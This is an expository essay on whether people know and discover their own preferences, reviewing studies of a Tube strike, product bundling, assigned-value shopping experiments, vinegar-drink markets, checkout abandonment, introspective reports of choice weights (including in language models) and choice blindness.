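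A diner who was certain that the curry was worth 3 would be harder to persuade. Advice wouldn't change her credence. When the stew ran out, she would have the soup. The canteen would have to offer her a discount worth more than 3 to get her to eat the curry, and even then she might not trust her own reaction to it.

In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) studied a real case of people briefly losing their usual option. A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed part of the London Underground and made many commuters find another way to work. In their 2015 working paper of the same title, they report that 171 of 270 stations were closed for at least part of the strike. They used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every weekday morning. According to Ormerod's newspaper column *Mind the gap*, the published article covers nearly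 100,000 people.

Commuters who left their usual route during the strike were less likely than others to use it afterwards. Larcom and colleagues studied people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. By the last working day in the data, the share who had switched was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their route during the strike than among those who hadn't. Some of these people might have been more inclined to switch anyway. If we count as affected only those whose usual station at either end had closed, the difference is 2.6 points. That probably understates the effect, since it treats people who lost a connecting station as unaffected.

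The affected commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. This average includes everyone who went back to their old route, so those who found a better one presumably saved much more.

The study concerns commuters' knowledge of London as well as of their own tastes. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike had a larger effect on people who lived in or travelled to areas where the distortion was worse. People on slow lines also seemed more likely to change. They had probably been wrong about how long the alternatives took rather than about wanting a quick commute. Others may have learned something about their tastes. One commuter told the BBC that he had tried the river boat, found it "a great journey" and thought he would take it again. The travel records can't show how many people switched because they discovered they liked a different route.

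Larcom and colleagues conclude that London commuters experimented too little. They reject the idea that the people who switched were like the 90 diners, who were wrong but had good reason to stop. The researchers valued a saving of 40 seconds a day, lasting for four years, at about £380. If commuters had been following the best rule for searching, trying their most promising alternative for one day would have had to cost them more than £380, which seems far too much.

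Larcom and colleagues assume in their calculation that commuters had accurate beliefs about how much they were likely to save. They acknowledge that a commuter who thought every other route was almost certainly slower could have been reasoning correctly from a belief that was too pessimistic. So the study makes it unlikely that most of these commuters were like the 1,000 diners, who had calibrated credences and stood to lose slightly more than they would gain from a trial, but it doesn't show whether the commuters' mistake was in their beliefs or in how they acted on them.

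Larcom and colleagues also calculate that the strike did more good than harm, although it made the affected journeys 4.5 minutes longer on average. According to a University of Cambridge summary, about one in 20 affected commuters kept their new route, and the time they saved would eventually outweigh everyone's delays. But the records end just over a week after the strike, so the claim relies on assuming that these commuters would keep saving time for years.

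### When someone else decides what gets tried

The strike made people try new things by accident, but a shop or an online platform can choose what its customers try. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose provider chooses which goods she gets and in what combinations. She observes only how much she enjoys the whole bundle, with some random variation, and uses all her past bundles to estimate how much she likes each good.

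Suppose Ana's canteen sells the curry only on a platter with a pudding. She thinks the curry is worth 3 and the pudding 8, so she expects 11. In fact the curry is worth 9 and the pudding 2, so she gets 11. Because the platter is as good as she expected, she has no reason to change either number, however often she eats it. More generally, Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can keep her from learning by choosing bundles in which the errors cancel out.

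A provider can even make an error worse. If the platter had two helpings of curry, Ana would expect 14 and get 20. She would be pleasantly surprised but couldn't tell which part had caused it, so she might give some of the credit to the pudding, which she already overrates.

A provider who doesn't know what the consumer is wrong about can still slow her learning by mostly offering what she has had most often, in the usual combinations. If Ana has always had bread with her soup, she will learn very little about how much she likes each one from having them together again. She would learn more from having soup on its own. Della Lena and colleagues compare this to recommendation systems that keep promoting whatever is already popular, and suggest that such systems could add some unusual combinations.

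The main historical illustration is Microsoft's decision in the 1990s to include its own web browser with Windows, which left users with less experience of rivals such as Netscape. Under the model, this could have kept people from finding out that they preferred another browser. The model doesn't show that they did, and a user who tried both and stayed with Microsoft's browser would have looked the same in the sales figures.

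## Experiments on learning and reporting one's own preferences

Sales figures can't show whether customers are right about their own tastes, because nobody has a separate record of those tastes to compare with the sales. Delaney and colleagues solved this problem by assigning people tastes. In February 2018 they recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to shop for ten fictional fruits and for bread. Each item was worth a fixed number of points to a participant, and she was paid for her points at the end. The 646 people who finished earned an average of $4.80, plus 50 cents for a questionnaire.

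### Shopping for fictional fruit

Every participant knew that a unit of bread was worth 65 points. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, and the values differed from person to person. Participants saw a starting guess for each fruit, which the instructions said was the true value plus a random positive or negative number. In each round, the shop sold bread and a random selection of the fruits, all at the same price. Once a participant bought a whole unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess for that fruit with its true value.

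Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points to a participant, but the starting guess on her screen is 55. Buying one unit instead of bread appears to lose her 10 points but would actually gain her 10, as would every later unit. If she never buys the fruit, the guess stays at 55.

The researchers gave participants either 10 or 20 rounds and enough money to buy either 3 or 6 units a round. They also varied how far off the guesses could be (up to 25 points or up to 49) and how often each fruit was on sale (in about a quarter of rounds or about half). Income matters because trying a fruit takes only one unit at any income, but a participant with more money can buy more of any good fruit she finds.

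| By the last round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Average guess minus true value, all goods | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Points earned that round, as a share of the most possible | 90.7% | 95.4% |

People with 20 rounds had tried about 87% of the goods by the end, and three quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. This doesn't show that they would have stopped for good, because someone with few rounds left has little time to use what she learns. Delaney and colleagues therefore calculated, for each round, the lowest guess of a fruit's value at which trying it could still be worthwhile, using assumptions that favoured testing. After 20 rounds, 12.4% of participants had tried every fruit above this cutoff and had still missed at least one that was better than bread. If we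 assume instead that people never buy a fruit just to learn about it, they have no reason to go on once they have tried everything that looks better than bread. On that assumption, 32.8% had stopped before finding every fruit that was better than bread. Participants' behaviour seemed closer to this second assumption. But the cutoff rises as the rounds run out, so the experiment can't show directly what people would do if there were no last round.

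Most differences between groups were in the direction the researchers expected. Participants with the larger income were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to have tried any given good. A fruit was about 11 points more likely to be tried if it was on sale in half of the rounds instead of a quarter. Noisier guesses made people more likely to try fruits that looked bad and less likely to try fruits that looked good. The effect changed direction at a guess of about 65, the value of bread. Contrary to expectation, people with 20 rounds ahead of them tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than people with 10, although they had more time to benefit. Delaney and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

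Participants also made plain mistakes. In 21% of their choices, they bought something they had already tried when something they knew to be better was on sale, which neither curiosity nor caution can explain. Most of these mistakes lost them less than 10 points a unit. Participants who followed the numbers on their screens exactly in the last round did no better than the others, and both groups got about 95% of what they could have had. So at least some of the points people were still losing at the end seem to have been lost through uncorrected wrong guesses rather than from these mistakes.

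The average error of the guesses was close to zero at first. By round 20, the guesses for fruits that participants had not tried were 15.3 points too low on average, which is the pessimism the theory predicts. However, the experiment measured only the numbers on the screen, not what participants thought of them. Participants knew that each guess contained a random error, so a careful one could have worked out that the fruits she had been avoiding were probably better than they looked. The result shows which errors participants left uncorrected, but not that they became pessimistic.

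### What assigned tastes can show

Because Delaney and colleagues assigned the values, they could compare each participant's choices with a true utility, which studies of real shoppers can't do. Assigning the values also meant that everyone started equally ignorant and that nobody got tired of a fruit. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people search when they know that some of their numbers are wrong. Many stop before they have found everything worth having, even when they give up little by trying a fruit and always learn its true value.

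The experiment can't show that people have stable tastes they can discover, because the researchers supplied the tastes. It also isn't clear that participants were ignorant of their preferences in the ordinary sense. They knew that they wanted money but not which fruits would pay. A gambler choosing between slot machines is in the same position, and nobody would say that he doesn't know what he likes. Like Ana, the participants assigned a false value to something they had never tried. But Ana has to judge for herself how much she enjoyed the curry, while the software displayed the answer to participants and stored it for them.

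Another laboratory experiment used real tastes. In each of 50 rounds, 140 people chose one of four styles of music, listened to a minute of it and rated how much they enjoyed it. Some chose among familiar styles such as pop and jazz, and others among traditional music from four continents. They sampled all the styles for about a dozen rounds and then concentrated more on particular ones, though less so when the music was unfamiliar. Their enjoyment was lower in the second half of the experiment than in the first, apparently because they got tired of the music they chose most. People seemed to be learning what they liked, but they may also have left some styles because they had had enough of them for one day. Experiments that assign values to the options avoid this ambiguity.

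### Practice with gambles

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis implies that odd choices should become rarer as people practise and see the results. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on choices like those in the Allais paradox. Repeating the choices alone made no difference, but participants violated expected utility theory less often when they saw how each gamble turned out.

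A related experiment with 62 participants measured how much weight people give to probabilities. Someone who treats a 5% chance of £100 as if it were a 10% chance might pay £10 for it, though it is worth only £5 on average. Participants who saw the outcome after every choice moved significantly closer to weighting each chance by its actual probability, while those who made the same repeated choices without seeing the outcomes straight away did not.

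These results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations also fit. People who watch gambles play out may be learning how rarely a 5% chance comes up, rather than learning about their own tastes. Calling the change a discovery also assumes that a person's true preferences weight probabilities at their actual size. Allais would have said that practice had trained people out of a reasonable preference.

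### Prices that change what people ask for

Even if people's choices settle down with practice, they may not have settled on tastes that they had all along. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, compares Plott's hypothesis with the "shaping hypothesis" of Loomes and colleagues. According to the shaping hypothesis, people begin with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them and use the market price to fill in the rest. In a simple version, a person's new asking price is

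old asking price + θ × (last market price − old asking price),

where θ is between 0 and 1. If she asked for £1 last time, the market price was 40p and θ is 0.5, she will now ask for 70p. If θ is 0, she ignores the market.

To find out which hypothesis was right, Tufano paid 200 students at the University of East Anglia to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet fizzy drink. He divided them at random into 32 small markets. Everyone drank a sample first, so they knew how unpleasant it was. Each student then gave the lowest payment she would accept for drinking a larger glass. The middle figure in each market became the price, and anyone who had asked for less drank the glass and received that price. Each market ran for six rounds.

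If the students were discovering their own fixed distaste for vinegar, the average asking price should have been much the same in every market, in the last period as well as the first, because they had been assigned to markets at random. In the first period, the averages were similar. A student's market accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices, and sorting 200 people into 32 groups at random would produce about 16% anyway. By the sixth period it accounted for 57%, as asking prices had moved closer together within each market and further apart between markets.

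Comparing the 32 markets shows that what a student ended up asking depended heavily on who else was in the room. An economist who watched only one market would have seen prices converge and might have concluded that the students had learned their own preferences. A student in a market with low prices may have come to mind the drink less, or she may have disliked it as much as before but changed her opinion of what it was reasonable to ask. Tufano takes the results as strong support for shaping, but he notes that Braga and colleagues looked for a similar effect of past prices and found no significant evidence of it. His results are also compatible with some discovery, since a student could learn from drinking the mixture that she hates it more than she expected and still rely on market prices to decide how much to ask.

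### Second thoughts at the checkout

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a shopper has learned about herself or about the product. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, try to separate the two using seven months of records from an online marketplace in Central Asia, covering about 1.67 million people who looked at mobile phones. The site's checkout page gives no information that shoppers haven't already had the chance to see, not even a delivery charge. Yet in 59% of cases, people who reached it looked at other phones or left instead of going straight on to pay.

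People who went to the checkout repeatedly tended to bring cheaper phones each time. After allowing for each feature's connection with price, the researchers found no similar trend in any other feature. They conclude that shoppers underestimate how much they care about money while comparing cameras and brands, and find out when they are asked to pay. They estimate that people underestimate their price sensitivity by 29.8% before the first checkout and by 19% after two.

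For example, suppose that spending an extra $100 on a phone actually lowers a shopper's utility by 10 units, and the better camera it buys raises her utility by 8. While browsing, she feels the $100 as a loss of only about 7, so she takes the better phone to the checkout. After two checkouts, she feels it as a loss of 8.1, just enough to make her choose the cheaper phone.

If this is right, making buying easier can be bad for buyers. Klein and colleagues used their model to simulate a button that skips the checkout page. The site's revenue rose, but when more than half of shoppers used the button, average utility per buyer fell by 5% to 9%.

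These percentages depend on the model, which assumes that people learn about the phones only while browsing and about their sensitivity to price only at the checkout. The records can't rule out that some people left to ask a spouse or look at another shop's website. A more basic problem is that the researchers support their interpretation with the theory that paying is painful. If the checkout page causes a brief pain that browsing doesn't, the shopper may care more about money at that moment than she did before or will tomorrow. The researchers treat the attitude she moves toward at the checkout as her true one. But if she abandons a good phone because of a moment's discomfort and then spends three years annoyed with a bad one, she understood her preferences better while she was browsing.

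### Reporting what drives a choice

All these studies infer what people want from what they do. Asking them would be simpler if they could answer accurately, but in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an influential argument that they mostly can't. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their argument as a claim that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and guess when they explain them afterward. If so, a shopper who says that she chose a flat for its kitchen is guessing, much as a stranger who watched her choose it would be.

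Morris and colleagues tested this by having each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent. For each choice, a table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards the participant reported how much weight she had given to each attribute. The researchers used her choices to estimate the weights she had actually given. For example, if she kept taking the home with less traffic even when it was smaller, traffic must have mattered to her more than size. They ran the home-rental study twice and then repeated it with films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

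The reports were mostly accurate. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

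A good match could still be guesswork, because people can infer their preferences from their past choices, as a stranger could. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid this observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. The participants must have had information that the observers lacked. This may have been direct awareness of how they were choosing, or something like the memory of living in a tiny flat. Experience of renting homes or choosing films didn't make people more accurate, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

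The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and senior academics' predictions were the least accurate. Still, participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than anyone else. The task was also easy in some respects, because it listed the attributes in a table and the instructions told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing.

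These people accurately reported the model they used to choose. The study didn't examine whether the homes they picked would have made them happy. Ana might correctly report that she never orders the curry because she avoids spicy food. An observer with all her receipts would agree, and the best statistical estimate of her weights would match her report. She would know exactly what her preference model contained, but the value it assigned to the curry would still be wrong.

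Researchers have run a parallel experiment on language models, where they can set the weights in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The choices followed random weights on the options' attributes, and the training text never stated these weights. The researchers then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by the models' choices, while models without this training did little or no better than chance. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning to choose in a certain way may simply have given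 them a tendency to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise treat the result as compatible with stored self-knowledge, whereas *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such reports at least partly to introspection.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on models whose internal workings they could examine. Partway through training, the largest model already chose well (its preference weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82), but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. More of the same training, with none on reporting, raised the second correlation to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately. The researchers then compared the parts of the trained network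 that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On average, the overlap was much greater in models that reported accurately, though some accurate models had little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from whatever drives its choices. It would describe its preferences correctly but lack the connection to them that knowledge requires. The study tested only simple preferences over five attributes, and its measure of overlap distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones.

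### Defending a choice one never made

A false belief about one's preferences can also change them. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them, which the researchers called choice blindness. In a study published in 2014, the researchers had people choose from the same pairs again, and the swaps made people more likely to choose the face they had first rejected.

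The participants were explaining choices they hadn't made, so their explanations can't have described what led to those choices. This seems to support Nisbett and Wilson against Morris and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Someone who has made 100 choices from tables of attributes can remember that she kept looking at the size, while someone who has glanced at two faces and preferred one may have no comparable reason to remember. The card trick shows that people can explain a choice fluently without knowing why they made it, or even which choice they made, but it doesn't show that their explanations are usually wrong.

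The false belief can become true, depending on what it is about. Suppose Ana chooses a poster of a harbour over one of a forest, but the shop wraps the forest by mistake and she doesn't notice. At home she tells Ed that she chose it for the greens, and a month later she picks the forest when she buys a poster for her office. Her belief that she chose the forest the first time will always be false, but her belief that she prefers the forest, which was false when she unwrapped it, may now be true.

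If her preference is her overall ranking, the second purchase is good evidence that it has changed. If it is a stable taste that she can only discover, she may still like the harbour better and be making the same mistake twice. If it is how much she enjoys looking at the poster, the purchase doesn't settle whether it has changed, because she may be choosing the forest only because she remembers choosing it before and assumes she had a good reason. To find out, an experimenter could tell her about the mix-up and offer her either poster. If she switches to the harbour, her liking for the forest depended on the mistake. If she keeps the forest, her preference began with a false belief but no longer depends on it.

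When believing that something is your favourite makes you enjoy it more, a true belief about which thing is your favourite may not maximize your utility. Suppose the harbour poster is worth 6 to Ana and the forest poster 5, but whichever she believes is her favourite is worth 2 more. If she believes she prefers the forest, it is worth 7 to her and the harbour 6. If she believes she prefers the harbour, it is worth 8 and the forest 5. Either belief is true if she holds it. After the shop wraps the forest by mistake and she comes to believe she prefers it, she chooses the better poster by her own true utility, and no amount of looking at the two posters will show her an error. But she gets 1 less than if the shop had wrapped the harbour.
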